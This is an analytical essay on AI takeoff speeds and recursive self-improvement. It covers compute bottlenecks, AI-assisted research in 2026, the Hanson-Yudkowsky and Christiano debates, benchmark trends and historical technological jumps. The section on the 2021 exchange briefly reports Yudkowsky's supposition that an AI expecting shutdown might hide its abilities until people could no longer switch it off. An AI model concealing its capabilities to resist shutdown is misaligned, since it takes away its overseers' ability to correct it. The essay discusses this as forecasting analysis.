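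Researchers estimate software progress indirectly. They measure how much models have improved, subtract the improvement that extra training compute would explain, and attribute the rest to better software. Any error in the compute figures therefore ends up in A, and since 2024 developers have published little about how they train their models. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from a 1.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency for training small models to a tenfold yearly gain for the whole process of building a model.

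Research effort is no easier to measure. Outsiders can estimate how many people a laboratory employs, but not how many of them are researchers, and they have almost no data on how much laboratories spend running AI systems for research.

If software has been improving at a steady rate, the growth in effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, and r is then the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues assume that A and R have both tripled every year. This makes r equal to 1, which is the threshold for accelerating growth, so the calculation doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

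### Does scarce computing power cap the process?

The model treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs chips for experiments as well as researchers. Even a million AI researchers might not discover much without chips to run their experiments on. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

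How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, neither input can replace the other, just as extra bicycle wheels are useless without more frames. When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and the scarcer one limits total output. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

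Suppose that researchers account for a third of research costs, which is about the share of model-training costs that Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI attribute to researchers' salaries. Let compute account for the rest. If the number of researchers then becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed, a standard production formula gives these ceilings:

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible increase in research effort |
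| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, unlimited AI researchers would be worth less than doubling today's budget, but if it is 0.9, they would be worth far more than any budget a company could raise. When σ is exactly 1, the gains from adding researchers have no ceiling, but a thousand times as many researchers increase research effort only tenfold.

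Epoch AI has argued that if the two inputs are complements, any software-driven acceleration will last only until compute runs short. It knew of no good estimate of how complementary they are in AI research, but noted that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy and that this should inform our expectations. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes this argument to answer it.

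One reply from those who doubt the bottleneck is that if a laboratory with much slower researchers would make much slower progress, as most people would expect, then one with much faster researchers should make faster progress. It would be odd if the benefit of faster thinking ran out at exactly the speed of OpenAI's current researchers. This argument makes some gain likely but doesn't establish how far the gain extends.

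Another reply is that the laboratories still spend most of their money on compute. When inputs are strong complements, companies spend a shrinking share of their budgets on whichever one becomes plentiful. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the laboratories' staff in the years for which estimates exist. The continued spending suggests that a shortage of people has not made extra compute nearly worthless.

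The most important reply is that better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Both inputs to research double, the ceiling rises with them, and r again determines what happens. But this reply holds only if experiments of a given kind stay useful. If researchers can learn about the newest models only from experiments of a similar size, and those models keep growing, more efficient software may not allow more of the useful experiments.

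Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures on compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, compute and researchers are substitutes, but when they account for the growing scale of the most advanced models, the same data imply that the two are complements. Limited compute would therefore cap the feedback only in the second model, and a decade of data from four companies can't show which model is right.

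Cunningham and colleagues suggest finding out by experiment. A laboratory could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, though better informed than anyone else's.

Scarce compute could also matter at the final stage, when developers train the improved model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones, so some improvements may pay off only with a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of A and training compute. With training compute fixed at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to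 10,000, but raising A further to a million adds nothing. However, researchers may have found improvements that suit large models because they were building large models. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of improvement.

People can be a bottleneck too, if AI can do only part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the ceiling for this case. Suppose that AI can do a share α of the tasks and that σ, now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. Even with unlimited compute, research capacity cannot exceed that of the human researchers alone multiplied by

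1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and no task can stand in for another, the ceiling is ten times human capacity, as in the earlier example where a tenth of the process can't speed up. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is a hundred times human capacity. With 99 percent of tasks automated, the ceilings rise to 100 times and 10,000 times, respectively. The last few percent of automation therefore matter far more than the first ninety, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate smoothly from the effects of partial automation so far.

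### What AI contributes to AI research in 2026

Whether "recursive self-improvement" has already begun depends largely on what the phrase means. METR (2026) found that some people use it for any feedback in which models help build better models, others for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and others only for fully autonomous improvement. In the first, weakest sense, it is certainly happening.

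Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI development changed at the company. Until 2023, people wrote the code that built its model, Claude. They then began to copy short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents, programs that write and edit files on their own. The company reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This probably overstates the gain, because an agent can produce long code as easily as short code, and writing more code does not necessarily mean getting more research done.

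Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions, an ability closer to the one that matters in the growth model. Claude models released in 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026. This is evidence that AI can develop good research judgement, though making a better choice on one decision is easier than directing a project for months.

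Estimates of the overall effect on productivity vary widely. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated theirs at between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's earlier trial with open-source programmers measured results and found that the tools of early 2025 reduced productivity. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but no comparable trial supports a fourfold gain.

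Records of spending are less subjective. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), a chart in an OpenAI report shows that the median researcher there spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. These figures show that OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful enough to use heavily, but not how much faster research is going, because they measure an input to research.

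Agents did much less well when METR tested them working alone. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each 1 percent gain took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed, and would cost about $2,500 in wages. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain would take one person nearly three years of full-time work.

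METR gave six AI models the already optimised code from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people to improve the code by about 4 percent. The agents made only small contributions. The test is hard because many people had already searched the same code for improvements, but frontier AI research is hard in much the same way.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. A new robot in an unpicked orchard quickly fills many baskets, and its output then falls until someone builds a taller one. If this is right, a burst of improvements after a new model arrives is weak evidence of the rate that the model can sustain. Other test results fit the comparison. According to system cards, models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail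 at complex debugging.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine such evidence in a rough calculation. They call the loop self-sustaining if AI progress would accelerate even without more people, chips or other outside inputs. Their model follows the loop from better software to more capable models, then to more research effort, and back to better software. Unlike the simple model, it does not assume that AI does all the research.

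One estimate of the required feedback measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, if better software helps as much as extra training compute does. With r equal to 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort. A one-point gain, such as the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would therefore have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

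Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI helped engineers. If the later report of a fourfold gain is correct, productivity doubled every eight points, or rose about 9 percent per point. The authors conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Reaching that threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

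This conclusion depends on r. If research effort has tripled each year, the different estimates of software progress lead to quite different thresholds.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Points within which research effort must double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times (training small models) | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| 2.5 times (training at the frontier) | 0.83 | 3.8 |
| 3 times (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 | 4.5 |
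| 3.5 times (whole process) | 1.14 | 5.1 |
| 10 times (whole process) | 2.1 | 9.4 |

A doubling every eight points does not meet the requirement in the first four rows but does in the last. An estimate of software progress that Epoch AI published in February 2026 would therefore reverse the conclusion.

I think the paper's conclusion is still more likely, because a doubling every eight points is too favourable an assumption. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate, and the figure covers only people's work, which is one part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises total effort only 1.6 times. Effort then doubles about every 24 points, which is too slow in every row of the table.

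The calculation is a weaker guide to what comes next, because it averages over 16 points and AI's effect on research has been growing. Early language models were no use to the people who built them. If one of the two doublings in productivity came in the last four points, the recent pace would already exceed the authors' threshold. They expect the effect to keep growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

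Progress could cross the threshold and then fall back below it. AI may speed up only some parts of building a model, and the other parts would then limit overall progress. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them need almost no compute, efficiency only doubles. Some improvements also have a maximum. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to help with the remaining parts.

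A spurt could also be narrow. AI research has many tasks with quick, reliable feedback, such as making a program run faster, and models learn these tasks most easily. Progress in software efficiency, programming and mathematics might therefore accelerate while abilities that are harder to test improve slowly. AI would then be improving itself faster and faster with little effect on most of the economy. The progress might later spread to other abilities, for example if the agents discovered algorithms that learn new skills from very few examples.

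According to METR, the most uncertain part of the feedback loop is how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. METR lists many reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

These calculations hold the supply of chips fixed, but companies use revenue from better models to buy more chips. The strengths of the loops roughly add up. If productivity doubles every eight points and r is 1, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, and the economic loops would need to supply only the other 0.44 to bring the total to 1. The economic loops are already operating: AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. But these loops are slower than the software loop, and investors still pay for most of the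 laboratories' spending in the hope of future revenue. They also depend on people outside the research. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

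## Would the change come as a jump or as a steep curve?

A feedback loop can sustain itself without producing a jump. In the accelerating case above, where the returns to research, r, are 1.2, the first doubling of software efficiency takes twelve months and the second about ten and a half, so a forecaster who expected another twelve would be wrong by less than seven weeks. The curve eventually becomes very steep, but a jump would require something else, such as developers finding a missing ingredient without which earlier systems barely worked, or AI crossing a threshold beyond which a small improvement has much larger effects. People who agree that AI will transform the world have disagreed since at least 2008 about whether the change would come as a jump.

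### The debate of 2008

Late that year, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* reprints the posts, with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

Yudkowsky expected a takeoff that was both rapid and local. In Hanson's description of the scenario, quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, a small team with one AI system and resources that are tiny on a global scale finds a single big innovation in software architecture. More computing power and the AI's own contributions then carry it to superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought this could take from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a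 history of the argument on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

He often compares AI with the evolution of humans. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. Chimpanzees still live much as monkeys do, but humans have mathematics and spacecraft. That change took only seven million years, or 1.4 percent of the time since complex animals appeared. The same share of the history of AI is about one year. There is no reason to expect AI to follow the same timeline, but the comparison shows how a long period of gradual improvement could end in a short period of dramatic change.

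Yudkowsky's other comparison is with a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split more atoms. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, the reaction dies out. If they lead to 1,001, it grows. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would become about 45 in the first case and about 22 billion in the second. A tiny, continuous change in design can therefore determine whether a system fizzles out or explodes.

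The nuclear pile is a better model of the outcome than of the time it takes. Just above the threshold, the reaction needs 693 generations to double. In a pile these pass quickly because each lasts a small fraction of a second, but if a generation of AI took a month to train, 693 of them would take 58 years. Doubling would be much faster with a larger gain per generation. But if AI designs improve continuously, the gain will be small before it is large. The pile is a good model of a sudden takeoff only if the generations are very short or the gain itself jumps.

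Hanson doubted that any single innovation would matter so much. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he observes that academic fields often reduce their subjects to simple essences, whereas organisms and industries improve through many small changes, and he expects intelligence to be more like them. He also reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, not from a new architecture. Much of the difference between a chimpanzee and an astronaut would then be accumulated and shared knowledge. If AI also advances through many small innovations that spread from firm to firm, no single project is likely to advance far faster than the rest of the economy.

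In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argues that the local scenario combines too many unlikely assumptions. Very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If one technology in ten had each of these properties, and the properties were independent, only one in a thousand would have all three. They may not be independent, since an advance in general problem-solving would be broad by nature and its owners would have good reason to hide it. Hanson gives the whole scenario a probability of "much less than one percent", but he includes a radical change in the AI's goals that its owners fail to notice, so his figure is not an estimate for rapid self-improvement alone.

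*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a transition of roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries, and then double every few months. Hanson expects the transition to happen across an economy, while Yudkowsky expects it to happen inside one project.

### Christiano's criterion

A decade later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up the gradualist side and gave it a numerical test. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. If it does, the takeoff counts as "slow". The four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because if output doubled during 2040, it would also have at least doubled between the start of 2037 and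 the end of 2040, unless the economy had been shrinking.

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expects somebody to build slightly worse AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, and expects it to already have nearly as large an effect on economic growth and military power. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern. "Slow" takeoff, as he uses the term, means that AI transforms the world before superintelligence arrives, and doesn't imply that superintelligence is far off.

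It would also be extremely fast by ordinary standards. World output now grows by 2.8 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19 percent a year. By AI Impacts' method, fitting 25 years of progress into four would count as a 21-year discontinuity, about twice what the group requires for a "substantial" one. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that people hear "slow" as a prediction of long timelines, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely. The article describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

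*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses a simple case to show how late the economic signs could appear. Suppose AI can replace people at any job, people keep producing one unit of output a year, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth since the previous year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
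| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

World output first doubles in a single year between years 5 and 6. In the four years before that, it rises by 98 percent, just short of the doubling needed for this takeoff to count as slow. If human output also grew by 3 percent a year, the four-year rise would exceed 100 percent and the takeoff would count as slow. People living through it would hardly notice the difference. In both cases, an economy growing at a healthy 7 percent would be doubling every year only three years later.

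If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, world output would rise by only about 12 percent in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which is no more than usual. The takeoff would therefore be very fast, even though AI output grew smoothly and exponentially throughout. So Christiano's criterion tests how steep the curve is and can't establish whether it has a gap. Whether growth looks like a jump also depends on the time scale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that the past 10,000 years of world output fit a single hyperbola, but that on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution "exploded out of nowhere".

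### The exchange of 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued in an online chat. Their views were closer than the labels suggest, since Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano had written that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it, and much of the argument was about how long before. He imagined AI that makes the whole field move twice as fast, then doubles the speed again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. Yudkowsky agreed that mediocre self-improvement would come first, but said it might come only a month or an hour earlier. Even if AI design advances in small steps, those steps may not take years.

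Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by arguing that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology, so it is no surprise if a few simple changes could have made them far better at it. AI companies do select for usefulness, and would soon make any simple change that greatly increased it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has neglected to set up a sales department. The company's sales leap when it finally opens one, but few companies would overlook something so profitable for long.

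Yudkowsky answered that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear power plants either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the resulting brain happened to be general enough to build power plants too. He concluded that a small design change can bring competence in many fields at once, and that AI developers might come across such a change.

His example shows that such a change is possible. But a sudden takeoff also requires developers to find one before they build less general systems that are still very useful. On this point, the evidence since 2021 favours Christiano. Coding agents now write much of the software at AI companies, while people still direct the research. An AI that can do a large part of AI research, but not all of it, is the intermediate stage he predicts.

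Yudkowsky also doubted that people could learn much about AI's progress from economic output. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay comes from approval and distribution, so a program that designed one in an hour would hardly affect GDP. An AI that expected people to switch it off might hide its abilities until they no longer could. He expected the world economy to keep growing by about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. If he is right, takeoff could fail Christiano's test even if the underlying abilities had grown smoothly.

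Christiano allowed for one way that smoothly improving technology could produce a sudden takeoff. If people refused to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to how good it was, and then changed their minds, abilities that had gone unused for years would take effect at once.

They also disagreed about whether heavy investment makes leaps less likely. Christiano thought that leaps happen mostly in neglected fields, where a large laboratory can suddenly overtake a single programmer. He expected that by the time AI was close to transforming the world, the industry would have invested trillions of dollars and tried all the promising approaches. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive system might be an odd prototype at the edge of a rich field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was. The technology investor Peter Thiel argues that people innovate only if they believe there are still secrets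 to discover, and Yudkowsky called Christiano's picture "perfectly anti-Thielian" because it left no such secrets on the path to AGI.

Yudkowsky and Christiano's most concrete dispute was about the board game Go. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a plain break in the trend. Christiano measured the strength of Go programs in stones, the head start a strong player gives a weaker one. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. An early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of about four years before, which was close to the trend, and DeepMind's later AlphaZero was about eight stones better than that. After allowing for the extra computing power, Christiano put AlphaZero about six years ahead of the trend.

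Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight because they made the curve look smooth, and he asked for Elo ratings instead. Christiano replied that his stones were already Elo differences of about 230 points each, and that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014. But when he recalculated directly in Elo, the jump was larger. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. It had made 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. He lowered this to a best guess of about ten years to account for faster hardware and the way self-play inflates ratings.

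A ten-year jump just meets AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity, so on Christiano's own figures Yudkowsky was right that AlphaZero broke the trend. Christiano's explanation also fits the facts, because few people had worked on computer Go before DeepMind gave it a large team. The case shows that AI can advance suddenly in a neglected field, but it is weaker evidence about fields such as programming, where many companies already compete.

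Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet because their forecasts for the next few years were nearly the same. Both expected steady progress, but Yudkowsky expected it to end with everyone suddenly dying. They eventually found a small disagreement over the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Yudkowsky gave AI a slightly higher chance than Christiano did of winning gold by the middle of the decade. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. These results slightly favour Yudkowsky, but they are better evidence of fast progress than of abrupt progress.

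### How a metric can create or hide a jump

The Go dispute was over two units for the same games, but changing what one measures can make a much larger difference. Suppose an AI must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the task 0.9²⁰ of the time, or about 12 percent. At 99 percent reliability per step, it completes the task 82 percent of the time, so a gain of nine percentage points per step raises the completion rate by about 70 points.

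The next table shows an AI whose error rate halves every year. The last column gives the length of task it completes in half of its attempts.

| Year | Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps | Steps at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 1% | under 0.01% | 3 |
| 1 | 90% | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 2 | 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 60% | 8% | 27 |
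| 4 | 98.75% | 78% | 28% | 55 |
| 5 | 99.4% | 88% | 53% | 111 |

Reliability per step seems to be levelling off. Success on 20-step tasks rises quickly and then slows, while success on 100-step tasks stays near zero for two years and then passes 50 percent within three. Task length doubles every year, as regularly as Moore's law. All four columns describe the same AI, and anyone who knew the error rate and the number of steps could have forecast them all.

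With real abilities, people seldom know the equivalent of the number of steps. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an argument about perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend on a standard perplexity test. The writer Gwern replied that no one could have predicted from the trend which score would make a model useful, or what it would then be able to do. Yudkowsky called the appeal to such trends a shell game, in which people point to a smooth curve and then promise that quite different abilities will also arrive smoothly.

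Christiano answered that he would also predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it and any benchmark then in use. If those were the wrong measures, he said, Yudkowsky should propose others. That seems reasonable, since nobody can check a prediction of a jump without knowing which measure is supposed to jump. But Gwern's objection still limits how reassuring a smooth curve can be, because the curve can show when a system is likely to reach a score but not what a system with that score will do.

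### What the measurements show in 2026

The sharpest rise in AI scores in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score at the test's release in March was 0.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation later reported scores of 30.2 percent on 24 July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7 percent on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

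In percentage points, progress sped up sharply, with the score rising 30 points in about four months and another 33 in the next six weeks. But the odds, meaning the score divided by its distance from 100 percent, roughly tripled every month in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the apparent acceleration depends on the scale.

The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra's 62.7 percent comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the fair basis for comparing companies. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory, a larger gain than six weeks of progress in models had produced.

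ARC-AGI-3 scores can show that an ability arrived quickly, but they can't show that it broke a trend, because the test first appeared in March and there are no earlier scores to compare. Designers also tend to choose problems that current AI can't solve, so scores on new tests start near zero and have plenty of room to rise. Two projects shared the gain, with Anthropic's model accounting for the first 30 points and OpenAI's for the rest, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

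Astra was only about three weeks ahead of the trend on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give the best scores as 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimated a trend of 15 points a year from data to the end of 2025. At that rate, the best score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 to about 166 by the time Astra came out.

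Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. At the earlier pace, the progress made in the 2.4 years to September 2026 would have taken about 4.6 years, so the discontinuity is a little over two years. A loop in which AI speeds up AI research would produce an acceleration, but so would more investment or better training methods. The pace has also been roughly steady since 2024 instead of continuing to rise.

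If one company released a system far ahead of all the others across many abilities, the index should show it. But a leap in one important ability might barely change the average, and a system that a company kept to itself would not appear. Scores can also rise in a straight line while effective computing power grows rapidly. If each doubling of that power adds 4.5 points, as in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, it must grow tenfold every year to add 15 points a year. Steady scores are weak evidence against Yudkowsky because he expects steady progress up to the threshold.

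METR's time horizon, like the last column of the table above, is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes 50 percent of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 214 minutes for GPT-5 and a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) later put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time.

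The time horizon can exaggerate a jump because it depends on how errors accumulate over a task. In the simple model, cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693, and an AI that caught all its own mistakes would have an infinite horizon without being infinitely intelligent. A sudden jump in the time horizon would therefore matter a great deal for how AI could be used, but it would not by itself prove that intelligence had jumped.

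At present the measure is more likely to miss a jump. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warns that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Sixteen hours would be roughly on trend, because a horizon that doubles every 89 days would grow from GPT-5's 214 minutes to 16 hours in a little over six months, and METR tested Mythos Preview about seven months after GPT-5's release. But the true figure could be much higher. Until METR has longer tasks, it can't reliably distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one that can complete a month's work.

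## Does history contain comparable breaks?

Most tests of AI have only a few years of results, too few to show how often progress departs abruptly from its earlier trend. Older technologies and the world economy have much longer records, though the earliest figures are partly guesswork.

### Jumps in single technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) collects cases from the history of technology. The researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, chose related measures and found data for 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They then calculated how many years early each advance came. Some trends were too irregular to extrapolate, so the researchers also judged which jumps were clear breaks.

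| Size of jump | Trends with at least one | Number of jumps | Events that caused them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years or more | 20 of 38 | 88 | 63 |
| 100 years or more | 15 of 38 | 39 | 29 |
| 100 years or more, and a clear break | 12 of 38 | 14 | 10 |

Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest breaks. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, the remaining eleven doublings would have taken about 5,500 years. AI Impacts, using fuller data, estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction,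 and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion developing the bomb. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a jump equal to roughly 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, which liners did not average until 1909. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but none could fly far enough to cross the ocean until 1919, so sixteen years of gains in speed entered the transatlantic record at once. Similarly, a steadily improving AI could suddenly become useful for a job once it was reliable enough to do it. Grace adds that someone watching the trends could have foreseen a similar jump when rockets became able to cross the Atlantic.

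How large a historical break looks depends on the trend it is compared with. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which fit the warships better. The hyperbola would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, but about forty years seem to have passed before anyone built a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

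Clear jumps of a century or more occurred in 32 percent of the trends, but this isn't the probability that AI will make one. The researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps, so they describe their results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. They may also have missed some jumps, because they studied several trends over short periods only. On average, they found one clear jump of this size per trend per thousand years. Applied directly to AI, that rate would give any one measure a 1 percent chance of such a jump per decade, but the average includes long stretches of ancient history with hardly any data.

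The group also counted jumps of at least a century in 11 of the 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product served its purpose. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference makes sense, because an engineer can build an enormous ship without building a useful one. The Great Eastern, for example, never filled its holds. A jump in one AI test score is therefore weaker evidence of a transformation than a jump in the work that AI can do.

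The study includes two cases from AI, and neither shows a jump of even ten years. One is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other is AlexNet, the program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, though the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

Several inventions had a more lasting effect on the rate of progress than on its level. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. The highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.4 degrees a year until researchers discovered a new family of materials in the 1980s, and then by 5.7 degrees a year. If growth in the whole economy has sped up in the same way, that is a closer precedent for the Singularity than any single invention.

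### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson thinks history contains at least two comparable breaks. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) divides two million years of estimated world output into three modes. Output grows exponentially in each mode until a faster one takes over. It doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years when they lived by farming. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gives a doubling time of 15 years for the industrial economy.

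The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new mode of growth brought a similar speedup, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's own forecasts vary more widely. In 1998 he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years, but in his 2000 paper he suggested it might be days. Two past transitions provide very little evidence for estimating the size of a third.

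Hanson based his forecast of when the next mode might begin on another regularity, that hunting and farming each multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next mode took over. At 15 years per doubling, the industrial mode would take 120 years to multiply output by 256. It had lasted about a century by 1998, so he thought a transition might come within the next fifty years or so.

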